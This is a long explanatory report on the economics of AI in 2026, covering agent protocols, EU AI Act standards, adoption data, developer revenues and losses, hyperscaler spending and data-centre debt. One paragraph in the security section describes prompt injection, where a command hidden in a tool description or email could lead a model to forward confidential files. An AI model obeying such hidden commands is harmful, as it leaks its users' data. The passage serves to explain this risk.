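| Published adoption figures | 97 million monthly downloads, 10,000 active servers (December 2025) | Over 150 supporting organisations (August 2026) | No official count |

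The Agentic AI Foundation is part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. Its top-tier members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (DBTA, *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation*). It gained 97 members in February 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) and another 43 by May (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members*, 2026). No such body backs OpenAI's format. When OpenAI introduced a newer interface in 2025 and recommended it for new projects, those who had copied the format each had to decide whether to adopt the new interface.

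These adoption figures come from the protocols' own promoters, and they measure interest better than use. *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (Soria Parra, 2025) reports the 97 million downloads, but these are downloads of software kits, which automated systems can download again each time they rebuild a program. *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (Linux Foundation, 2026) already reported "more than 150" organizations in April, so the published figure did not change in four months. Support from direct competitors is better evidence. OpenAI adopted Anthropic's protocol within four months of its release, and IBM merged its own agent protocol into A2A.

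### Permissions, security and liability

With a shared protocol, 10 models and 50 tools need only 60 adapters, but someone still has to decide what the model may do in each of the 500 pairings. A firm may let a model read invoices but not pay them, or pay them only up to €500. The Model Context Protocol (2026) documentation makes the host responsible for enforcing security boundaries. The protocol therefore standardizes how requests are sent, while the host's makers and the firm decide which requests to allow.

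Security is harder because a language model reads instructions and data as the same kind of text. A dishonest server operator can hide a command in a tool's description, and a stranger can hide one in an email the model later opens. If the model can also send email, the hidden command might make it forward confidential files. Under MCP's June 2025 rules, hosts should distrust tool descriptions from unverified servers and obtain the user's consent, according to a summary by rkalani1. But a user who has to approve fifty requests a day will probably stop reading them.

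When Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in 2025, it listed agent identity, delegated authority, security and reputation as areas that still needed standards. Version 1.0, from March 2026, added cryptographic signatures to agent cards. A signature can show who issued a card but not whether the agent has its owner's permission to spend money. If a buyer's agent orders 10,000 parts instead of 1,000 and the supplier's agent accepts, the firms would still need a contract or a court to decide who pays, even if both agents followed A2A.

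### How late standards helped to delay Europe's AI rules

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score credit. The law sets general requirements and leaves much of the detail to technical standards written by two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC. The European Commission reviews each standard and, if it reflects the law, has it cited in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Authorities presume that a company following a cited standard meets the requirements that standard covers. A company may comply in another way, but it must then show that its approach meets the requirements.

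In May 2023 the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025. It later moved the deadline to August 2026, when the high-risk duties were due to begin. By September 2025 the committee expected to deliver its first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). The presentation attributes the delay to technical difficulty, the need for consensus among participants from more than 20 countries, and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. adamleonsmith adds that the regulator wanted standards in areas with no established practice to write down.

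In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC asked a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed draft standards and allowed a draft to skip its final vote if the public consultation went well, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus.

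A month later the Commission proposed delaying the duties until 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, with a final start date for each. Lawmakers kept the final dates but dropped the link to standards. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, 16 months later than first planned, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, a year later than planned. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review, six days before the first duties would have started.

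The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives late standards, missing guidance and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for the postponement. The Commission was under pressure to cut regulation anyway. Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that business groups wanted more time, while NGOs disputed the need for it. Late standards therefore seem to have been a real cause of the delay, but also a convenient argument for people who wanted it for other reasons.

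The first standard, on quality management, came out in July 2026, and the Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) lists the standards on risk management, human oversight, cybersecurity and bias as still drafts in July. The duties will begin even if these standards are delayed again, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

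In the short run, the delay probably makes it easier to sell AI in Europe. A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the new date can keep selling the same model afterwards without the extra duties, as long as its design does not change significantly. That gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes, even ones that would make the system safer.

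### Why factories took decades to gain from electricity

The economic historian Paul David described an earlier delay of this kind in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in the early 1880s. In 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share reached about half only around 1920.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Owners built compact factories with several storeys to keep the machines close to the engine. Many of the first owners to switch to electricity replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

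The larger gains came when factory owners gave each machine its own electric motor. They could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. Owners had little reason to scrap old buildings that were still sound, and engineers had to learn how to design the new kind. David attributes roughly half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s to the spread of these motors. An office that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps every form and approval step is much like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept the belts.

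Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* why the early years of adopting a technology can look worse than they are. If a firm with 100 employees making 100 units a year assigns 10 of them to redesign the work and clean up its data, output falls to 90. Measured productivity drops by 10%, because statisticians don't count the new process as output. If output later rises to 120, measured productivity rises by a third, which overstates the improvement because part of it is a return on the earlier, uncounted work. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like a J. *The Productivity J-Curve* estimates that counting such investments for computer hardware and software would put American productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017.

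The J-curve is hard to test early on because firms that invest wisely in AI and firms that waste money on it both have higher costs and no extra output.

### What the adoption data of 2026 show

The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census Bureau question (*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026). That is about 6 percentage points a year, compared with roughly 2 for electric motors in factories between 1899 and 1920. AI seems to be spreading about three times as fast, but this comparison overstates its lead. A firm can count as an AI user when a few employees draft emails with a chatbot, whereas David's figures measure how much of the factories' machinery ran on electricity.

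McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* comes closer to measuring reorganisation. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed flat at 37%. This is what the J-curve would lead you to expect at this stage, though it is also what you would see if many of the projects were failing. (The figures are companies' own reports, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI.)

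AI developers' revenue has grown much faster than the number of firms using AI. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News, to over $40 billion by August 2026, according to The Business Times, while the share of firms using AI in the Census data grew by about a fifth. Consumers account for some of the difference, and much of the rest probably comes from existing business customers using AI far more, especially for programming. Software teams already keep their work as text and have automated tests to check it, so they can hand tasks to an agent with little reorganisation. AI developers can therefore sell much more computing long before the average firm changes how it works. To keep growing at this rate, however, they will eventually need customers whose work is much harder to reorganise.

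## Paying for AI from profits, sales and shares

AI developers' sales are growing fast, but they still fall far short of the cost of the data centres now being built. Most of the remaining money comes from the profits of large technology companies, from investors who buy shares, and from loans and leases.

### From a customer's payment to a chip order

Many of Anthropic's customers pay by the token, the small unit of text, code or images that a model reads or writes, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion, or 55% of its revenue, on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power and use such income to pay for electricity, staff and more accelerators. Accelerator makers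 in turn pay TSMC and the memory companies.

Customers covered less than half of OpenAI's costs in the third quarter. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives quarterly revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, which implies costs of about $20.9 billion. Investors' money has to cover the difference.

| Source of money | What it wants in return | How quickly it can pull back |
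|---|---|---|
| AI customers | Cheaper or better work | At once if they pay by use, often within a month if they subscribe |
| Hyperscalers' profits | Cloud sales, and protection for search and advertising | Months for new orders, years for signed contracts |
| Venture investors | A higher share price when the company lists | They can refuse the next round but rarely get money back before a listing |
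| Sovereign funds | Long-term returns, sometimes data centres at home | As for venture investors |
| Stock-market investors | A rising share price | Within seconds |
| Chip suppliers | A rising share price and future orders | They can refuse the next investment |

Stock-market investors can leave fastest, but their selling doesn't reduce the company's cash, because other investors buy their shares. If the share price falls, though, the company has to issue more shares the next time it raises money. To raise $50 billion, a company worth $1.5 trillion has to issue new shares equal to 3.3% of the existing ones, and a company worth half as much has to issue 6.7%. Valuations can fall quickly. In October some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering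 costs* (2026).

### Hyperscalers now spend more than they take in

Operating cash flow is the cash that a company's business brings in before it invests any. Free cash flow is what remains after capex, and it usually pays for dividends and share buybacks. Epoch AI used the accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from mid-2023 to early 2026 to project that their capex would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Over that period, their operating cash flow grew by 23% a year and their capex by 70%.

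Capex overtook cash flow on time or a quarter early. From January to September, the five companies had cash flow of $542.9 billion and capex of $556.9 billion, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout*. Advisor Perspectives (2026) dates the crossover to the second quarter. The investment bank Jefferies put the hyperscalers' free cash flow at a positive $7 billion that quarter, as Business Today's *AI boom's hidden bill* reports, but it seems to have left out Oracle. Oracle's capex exceeded its operating cash flow by about $24 billion in the year to May, or about $6 billion a quarter, based on figures in Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026). Including Oracle would bring the five companies' combined free cash flow close to zero.

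The third quarter was much clearer. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times, gives these figures. The last column adds Epoch AI's projections from June.

| Company | Capex, Q3 2026 ($ billion) | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 ($ billion) | Projected crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 75.8 | −33.5 | Around mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | over 50 | −9.1 | Q1 2027 |
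| Meta | 35 | −2.1 | Q3 2027 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | +18.6 | Q3 2028 |

Together the four were about $26 billion short, more than twice the $12 billion that Jefferies had expected. Alphabet went negative two quarters ahead of Epoch AI's date for it, and Meta four quarters ahead. One bad quarter could be temporary, and Amazon collects a lot of cash at the end of the year, but the four also planned another $232 billion of capex before January.

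These companies are still very profitable, partly because accounting rules spread the cost of a chip over several years. They first freed up cash by cutting share buybacks from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion over the nine months, which gave them an extra $68 billion but left little more to cut. They now have to use savings, borrow or sell shares, and Finance.ua reports that Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion. The four companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after their third-quarter reports, but Meta, Alphabet and Amazon have still raised their spending forecasts.

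### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and spend

The two developers' accounts differ in reliability. Anthropic had to publish a prospectus before listing its shares, and American prospectuses normally contain audited yearly accounts and unaudited quarterly ones. OpenAI publishes no accounts. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that OpenAI's audited 2025 statement leaked through the writer Ed Zitron and that the Financial Times verified it.

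| Figure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Revenue $13.07 billion, operating loss $20.92 billion | Audited, but leaked |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Revenue $4.6 billion | Prospectus, full year |
| Anthropic, Q3 2026 | Revenue $16.96 billion, operating loss $0.57 billion | Prospectus, single quarter |
| OpenAI, Q3 2026 | Revenue $10 billion, adjusted operating loss $10.9 billion | Investor presentation, through press reports |
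| OpenAI, late 2026 | More than half of revenue from businesses | Statement by its president, Greg Brockman |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Revenue at a rate of about $50 billion a year | Press report |

The last figure is a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. Dir.bg's *OpenAI губи над 10 млрд. долара за тримесечие въпреки рекордните приходи* notes that investors had heard a figure about $20 billion higher a month earlier. Third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $40 billion a year, so the lower figure is much easier to believe.

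OpenAI's adjusted loss leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report that relays the Wall Street Journal. With that included, OpenAI lost $13.5 billion, almost 24 times as much as Anthropic. (Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026, $80.7 billion, looks far worse than it was. Most of it reflects notes that investors can swap for shares. The notes gained value as the company did, and accounting rules treat that gain as Anthropic's loss even though no cash left the company.)

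In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic's compute bill was nearly $10 billion for the third quarter, more than for the first half of 2026 and up from $433 million for all of 2023. The increase probably explains much of Anthropic's swing from a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter to a loss in the third. OpenAI had committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI. That averages $12.5 billion a quarter, more than OpenAI's third-quarter revenue.

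Anthropic's position is stronger but depends on very fast growth. Its revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second. At 47% a quarter, revenue would grow 4.7-fold in a year, only slightly faster than the company's compute spending. If revenue growth slows much further and growth in compute spending doesn't, Anthropic will need investors' money to cover larger losses.

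### Selling shares to pay for compute

Anthropic's last private round raised $65 billion at a valuation just under $1 trillion (The Decoder, *Claude maker Anthropic files for IPO with the SEC*). In November the company sold about 980 million shares to the public at $83 each (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, passing the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Chip and cloud companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately. The shares closed their first day at just over $97, even though American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

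Anthropic held $131.8 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the two sales bring that to about $239 billion. That total is more than three times the $69.8 billion of purchases and leases due within a year, but only 27% of the $895.4 billion Anthropic has committed to in total. Future sales or investors will have to cover the rest, unless Anthropic can drop some of the agreements that are still conditional.

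OpenAI is finding money harder to raise. It wanted around $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion and held talks with SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi state-backed fund MGX, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*. By early November it had reportedly secured $11 billion, about as much as it lost in the third quarter, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). On 2 December, Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* said the company was struggling to complete a smaller round. Radar Digital is a minor outlet, but the lower valuation also suggests that OpenAI is having trouble raising money. Brockman thinks OpenAI will be ready to list in 2027, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales*.

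### Building in stages

A company can reduce its risk by building one data centre, watching what customers pay to use it, and only then committing to a larger one. Suppose a $40 billion site would earn $60 billion if demand is strong and $20 billion if it is weak, with equal odds (all invented figures). If the company commits at once, it gains nothing on average:

½ × 60 + ½ × 20 − 40 = 0

If a small site first shows which case holds, the company builds the large one only when demand is strong:

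½ × (60 − 40) = $10 billion

Waiting is worth $10 billion here if customers don't go to rivals in the meantime. If rivals take enough of them to cut the strong case from $60 billion to $40 billion, staging gains nothing either.

Long lead times make AI harder to finance. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic has to book much of its capacity years ahead, before it knows how much customers will use. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained in December 2025 that some companies were "YOLO-ing", or betting recklessly. Kim argues in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI's early buying now looks right because Anthropic underestimated demand. Anthropic has since made very large commitments, though only 8% of the total falls due within a year.

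### The revenue needed to recover $700 billion a year

The four largest spenders could reach $740 billion of capex in 2026. To see what sales would recover $700 billion of it, assume that all of it goes on AI, that the new capacity sells steadily for five years from the day the money is spent, and that it is then worth nothing. Gross margin here means the share of revenue left after running costs, such as electricity and staff, but before the cost of chips and buildings. Then

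yearly revenue = $700 billion ÷ (5 × gross margin)

At a 60% margin, companies need $233 billion a year in sales to recover $140 billion. Investors also want a return, and 10% a year on the money not yet recovered raises the amount companies must recover each year from $140 billion to $185 billion. If companies keep spending $700 billion every year, by the fifth year they need to recover the cost of five years of building at once.

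| Gross margin | One year's capex, no return ($ billion a year) | One year's capex, 10% return | Five years' capex, 10% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 350 | 462 | 2,308 |
| 60% | 233 | 308 | 1,539 |
| 80% | 175 | 231 | 1,154 |

OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $108 billion. That is roughly a third of the $308 billion in the middle row and a fourteenth of the $1.5 trillion beside it. Much of this revenue doesn't reach the data-centre owner. If a developer pays the owner 55% of its sales revenue and the owner keeps 60% of that after running costs, only 33 cents of each dollar of sales is left to recover capex. Developers would then need sales of $424 billion a year before anyone earned a return.

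However, several of the assumptions are too harsh. Capex also pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, buildings last much longer than five years, and Meta and Google use AI to sell advertising. Microsoft, Google and Amazon had $126 billion of cloud revenue in the second quarter, 38% more than a year earlier. Adding all of it to developers' sales would count some dollars twice, because developers are cloud customers. At their third-quarter growth rates, OpenAI and Anthropic would pass $424 billion within a year. Companies rarely keep growing that fast as they get larger, and Anthropic's growth has already slowed.

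### When chip makers invest in their customers

Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, TSMC, Google and Microsoft agreed to invest $26 billion in Anthropic. According to Playtech's *OpenAI își crește veniturile cu 50%, dar pierde și mai mulți bani*, they will buy non-voting shares at the public price, but only if the listing goes ahead. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are also backing Meta's share sale.

Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of shares in a customer, which spends all the money on the chip maker's chips. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, the chip maker reports $10 billion of revenue and owns the shares, but its cash falls by only $3 billion. It gets the stake cheaply, and the revenue is weak evidence that anyone else wanted the chips.

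The main argument that suppliers' money funds real demand is that chips are in short supply. AMD says demand exceeds supply, and Micron has contracted over 75% of its deliveries for fiscal 2027, according to Fakti.bg. If other buyers would have taken the same chips, an investment mostly changes who gets them. The investment also lets a fast-growing customer order before its revenue arrives. Anthropic's third-quarter sales exceeded its compute spending by about $7 billion, and the $26 billion is less than 3% of its commitments, so most of its orders don't depend on suppliers' money.

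There is also a good case that Nvidia's backing of AI companies inflates demand for its chips. Fakti.bg cites estimates that these companies could provide about a quarter of Nvidia's revenue next year, which would be around $108 billion even if quarterly revenue stays at the latest figure of $107.6 billion. If some of them could not pay without Nvidia's help, its revenue overstates demand, and factories may expand to meet orders that later disappear. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has warned that several chip makers are planning around the same few customers. His warning deserves some weight because he buys chips and would benefit from a glut. The inflated-demand argument applies better to OpenAI than to Anthropic, because OpenAI's sales cover less than half of its costs.

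Telecoms suppliers also financed their customers in the 1990s, mostly with loans. The equipment maker Lucent offered the American network company Winstar up to $2 billion of credit, and Winstar went bankrupt in 2001. Shares have no repayment date, so Nvidia's stakes can't push a customer into default as a loan can, but the stakes can still become worthless.

### Railways, telecoms and Perez's account

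Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networks reached 1.4% of American GDP in early 2026, up from 0.7%, according to Epoch AI. American telecoms investment peaked at just over 1% around 2000. During Britain's railway mania, railway investment was about 7% of British GDP in 1847, according to the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko. Railway shares lost roughly two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, yet the network grew from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to 6,000 in 1850. The telecoms crash left many companies bankrupt and much optical fibre unused, but that fibre later carried internet traffic cheaply.

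The economist Carlota Perez generalized from such episodes in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). During what she calls installation, financiers chase quick gains from a new technology and pay for more infrastructure than customers can yet support. A crash follows, and governments write new rules. In the deployment period, companies with established customers spread the technology through the economy, and financiers fund what those companies need. Investors lose money in the crash, but the country gets its railways or cables years earlier than it would have from cautious lenders.

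One objection to Perez's sequence is that it is hard to test, because she fitted it to only five past revolutions. After the dot-com crash, her account pointed to a long period of deployment, but the 2008 financial crisis came instead. She then argued that the two crashes were parts of a single turning point. Because her account can be made to fit an extra crash, it gives investors little help in judging when the next one will come. Perez has also placed AI within the computing revolution that began in 1971, so it is unclear why AI should go through another installation boom.

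An AI crash might also leave less behind than her examples did. Railway lines and fibre stayed useful for decades, but much of the AI money goes to chips that companies expect to use for about five years. The buildings, substations and power lines would last longer.

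## Borrowing to buy chips and data centres

Lenders have even more reason than shareholders to care how long a chip stays useful, because borrowers must repay by a fixed date, whatever their chips can earn by then. Even so, Goldman Sachs estimated that hyperscalers had already issued $296 billion of debt in 2026 and forecast $440 billion for 2027, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%*, which relays CNBC. Bank of America expects all AI-related borrowing to reach $685 billion in 2027 and then fall to $531 billion in 2028.

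### The main forms of debt

| Form | What repays the lender | What the lender can claim if payments stop |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate bond | The whole company's income | A share of whatever other creditors have no prior claim to |
| Chip-backed loan | Fees from particular customer contracts | The chips and the income from those contracts |
| Lease | The tenant's rent | The owner takes back the building or the chips |
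| Securitised data-centre debt | Rents from a pool of finished buildings | The buildings, with senior lenders first in line |
| SPV with private credit | Usually rent from one site | The site, plus any guarantee from the tenant |

A special purpose vehicle (SPV) is a separate company that owns an asset and borrows against it. Private credit means loans from investment funds and insurers rather than from banks or the public bond market. These forms of financing overlap, since an SPV can also issue bonds or take out a chip-backed loan.

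In a securitisation, the owner divides the debt into layers. Suppose an owner pools buildings worth $100 million and sells $70 million of senior bonds and $15 million of junior bonds. If the buildings fetch only $75 million, the senior bondholders get all their money back, the junior bondholders get $5 million of their $15 million, and the owner gets nothing. Securitisation suits finished buildings with tenants much better than a half-built site that earns no rent.

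### Meta's Hyperion financing

Hyperion is a data-centre campus that Meta is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Its financing works like this:

1. **Ownership.** In October 2025 Meta (2025) announced a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital to develop and own the campus. Blue Owl's funds hold 80% and Meta 20%, and the two share development costs of about $27 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025).
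2. **Lending.** Blue Owl's side raised much of its share through an SPV called Beignet Investor, which sold debt to the bond manager PIMCO and others. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Represents Blue Owl on Joint Venture with Meta* (2025) describes this as a private sale. The notes total about $27.3 billion and run until May 2049.
3. **Cash.** Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion in cash, and Meta took $3 billion out of the venture, Verdict reports.
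4. **Rent.** Meta manages the construction and will lease the whole campus from 2029. The first leases last four years, and Meta can extend them to a total of twenty. The rent pays the interest on the notes and gradually repays them.
5. **Exit.** Meta has guaranteed a minimum value for the campus during its first 16 years of operation. The guarantee starts at about $28 billion and declines over time.

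In a hypothetical case, Meta leaves after four years, when the guaranteed value is $25 billion and the venture still owes its lenders $24 billion. If the campus sells for $10 billion, Meta pays the missing $15 billion. The lenders get $24 billion and the owners keep $1 billion. Without the guarantee, the lenders would have lost $14 billion. Meta therefore bears most of the loss, followed by the owners, and the lenders lose money only if the sale and the guarantee together don't cover the debt.

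Perera (2026) adds in *The Clocks on One Building* that Meta does not automatically have to pay when it leaves, because the contract sets other conditions. The rating agency S&P judged that the guarantee would repay the remaining debt in most plausible cases, and rated the notes A+, one step below Meta itself. If Meta renews four years at a time, it can leave after 4, 8, 12, 16 or 20 years. The guarantee seems to cover the first four of these dates, and the notes come due at about the fifth, which suits the lenders.

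Meta keeps the venture's debt off its balance sheet. Accounting rules require a company to include a venture if it both controls the decisions that most affect the venture's results and has a large exposure to those results. Meta says it does not control those decisions, which include finding new tenants and selling buildings. Meta may be right, but investors estimating what it could owe should still count the guarantee. The guarantee would cost Meta most after data centres had fallen in value, which is also when Meta would be most likely to want to leave.

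The $27 billion pays for buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. The chips cost extra. In July 2026 Meta raised its basic budget for the campus from $10 billion to $50 billion (Baeza Garcia, *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center*, 2026).

Households in Louisiana carry some risk too. The utility Entergy is building three gas turbines to supply Hyperion under a 15-year agreement. Campaigners asked regulators to investigate whether the new ownership weakened the protection for other customers, but the regulators declined, according to Business Report's *Regulators say Meta data center ownership shift doesn’t warrant investigation*. Entergy says the agreement is irrevocable and that a parent company guarantees it. But gas plants usually run for much longer than 15 years, so other customers could have to pay for the turbines if Meta leaves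 when the agreement ends.

Meta used the same structure in July 2026 for a campus in El Paso, Texas, with BlackRock's funds as the 80% owner. The interest rate on the $12.5 billion of debt was about 7.5%, roughly half a point more than Hyperion's, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Pays 7.5% on $12.5 Billion Data Centre Debt*. The difference adds about $63 million a year in interest. Investors ordered only 1.6 times the amount on sale, which The Business Times' *BlackRock raises US$12.5 billion of debt for Meta data centre* treats as weak demand. The extra interest was still far too small to stop a company with Meta's profits from building.

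### What a chip has to earn per hour

A company that borrows to buy a chip needs to charge at least

price per hour = (K × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ) + running cost) ÷ (8,760 × utilisation)

where K is the cost per chip, including its share of the site, r is the yearly interest rate and n is the chip's useful life in years. The first term is the level yearly payment that pays off a loan of K over n years, as with a mortgage. There are 8,760 hours in a year, and utilisation is the share of them that customers pay for.

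With illustrative values of $50,000 per chip, 10% interest, a five-year life, running costs of $2,500 a year and 80% utilisation, the yearly payment is $13,190 and the price is

($13,190 + $2,500) ÷ 7,008 hours ≈ $2.24

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Break-even price per hour |
|---|---|
| None | $2.24 |
| Interest at 14% instead of 10% | $2.43 |
| Utilisation of 60% instead of 80% | $2.99 |
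| Rental prices fall by 20% a year | $3.20 in the first year |
| Useful life of three years instead of five | $3.23 |

Shortening a chip's life by two years raises the price by 44%, while raising the interest rate by four percentage points adds only 9%. The interest rate would have to reach about 29% to raise the price as much as the shorter life does. It is therefore more important for a lender to check the borrower's estimate of chip life than its credit rating.

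Falling rental prices do almost as much harm as a shorter chip life, even though the chip works for all five years. The owner then has to earn most of its money early, and a new competitor with better chips could prevent that.

Software can help by getting more work out of each chip. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure*, a paper by Microsoft engineers, reports that handling short and long requests on separate groups of machines roughly halved the number of GPUs needed for one peak hour of real traffic. That is worth far more than a few points off the interest rate. (The paper also suggests that investors' capacity for risk may have reached its limit, but offers no measurement of this.)

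### The dispute over chip life

A chip's depreciation is the part of its cost that a company counts against each year's profit. A company that assumes its chips will last longer reports less depreciation each year and more profit, for the same cash spending. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, accused the hyperscalers of assuming far too long a life for their chips. He argued that chips stay competitive for two or three years and that the companies would understate their depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

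The assumption matters a great deal at CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, which depreciates its servers over six years. Its depreciation was $1.89 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If nearly all of that was for servers, a five-year life would have raised depreciation by about $380 million, more than the company's operating profit of $207 million.

Rental prices so far in 2026 support the longer estimates of chips' useful lives. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in August that older chips were renting at prices last seen years earlier, Fortune (2026) reports. In November the company said that rents for its Ampere and Hopper chips had risen 30% to 50% in a single quarter, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). Nvidia introduced Ampere in 2020 and Hopper in 2022, so customers are still renting a six-year-old design.

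CoreWeave rents out these chips and borrows against them, so it has a strong interest in showing that they hold their value. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with a life of two or three years under present conditions. But the old chips did not improve, so a price jump of that size in three months must come mostly from the shortage of new ones. Burry's estimate could therefore be wrong for chips bought in 2021 and right for chips bought in 2026, which will compete with a much larger supply if factories catch up with demand around 2028.

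Limited electricity could also shorten a chip's useful life. The work new chips do per watt grows by perhaps 40% a year, or more than fivefold over five years. An owner with a full site who can't get more power may remove chips that still work to make room for better ones. For now, new chips are so scarce that many owners would struggle to replace their old ones.

### CoreWeave's debts

The first four rows come from the results CoreWeave (2026) published in November. The Business Times' *CoreWeave’s banks to sell US$4.5 billion Meta-tied loan next week* gives the capex. The last four rows come from Freedom Bunker's *CoreWeave Pops On Beat And Raise* (2026), a repost from the financial blog ZeroHedge, which is openly sceptical of the company.

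| Third quarter of 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.66 |
| Operating profit | 0.21 |
| Net interest expense | 0.85 |
| Net loss | 0.71 |
| Capex | 14.5 |
| Cash from operations | 1.98 |
| Debt at the end of September | 46.9 |
| Debt due within a year | 10.6 |
| Unrestricted cash | 4.1 |

CoreWeave's interest was four times its operating profit. The company expects interest to rise to between $1.05 billion and $1.15 billion in the fourth quarter, and expects capex of $37–39 billion for the whole year. The debt figure excludes its $18.7 billion of operating leases, most of which is rent due in later years.

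CoreWeave's rapid growth makes its accounts look worse, because a new site adds interest before it adds much revenue. Its revenue rose by 168% in a year, and it expects to end 2026 with annualised revenue of $20–21 billion and annualised interest of about $4.4 billion. If it stopped building, it could probably pay its interest, but it would still have to refinance much of the $10.6 billion due within a year.

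CoreWeave has signed contracts worth $132.5 billion and needs more money to deliver them. Freedom Bunker cites two estimates of how much, $76 billion from Bernstein and $22.9 billion from Goldman Sachs. Goldman's estimate assumes that customers pay 20% of their contracts in advance, and it rises to $36.7 billion without those payments. CoreWeave expected about $9 billion of prepayments and deposits within three months of its November results, so it depends on its customers' ability to raise money as well as its own.

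### Why one company pays two interest rates

In late November CoreWeave's bonds due in 2032 traded below 75 cents on the dollar, at a yield of about 16.7%. At the same time its banks were offering investors a $4.3 billion loan at 3.25 points above a benchmark rate, or about 7 to 7.5%, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave kicks off sale of US$4.3 billion loan tied to Meta*. Investors ordered more than $10 billion of it. UDN's *需求強！CoreWeave籌43.5億美元、認購金額破百億 成功壓低借款成本* reports that the loan closed at $4.35 billion and 3 points above the benchmark. Borrowing the same sum at the bonds' yield would have cost roughly $400 million more a year.

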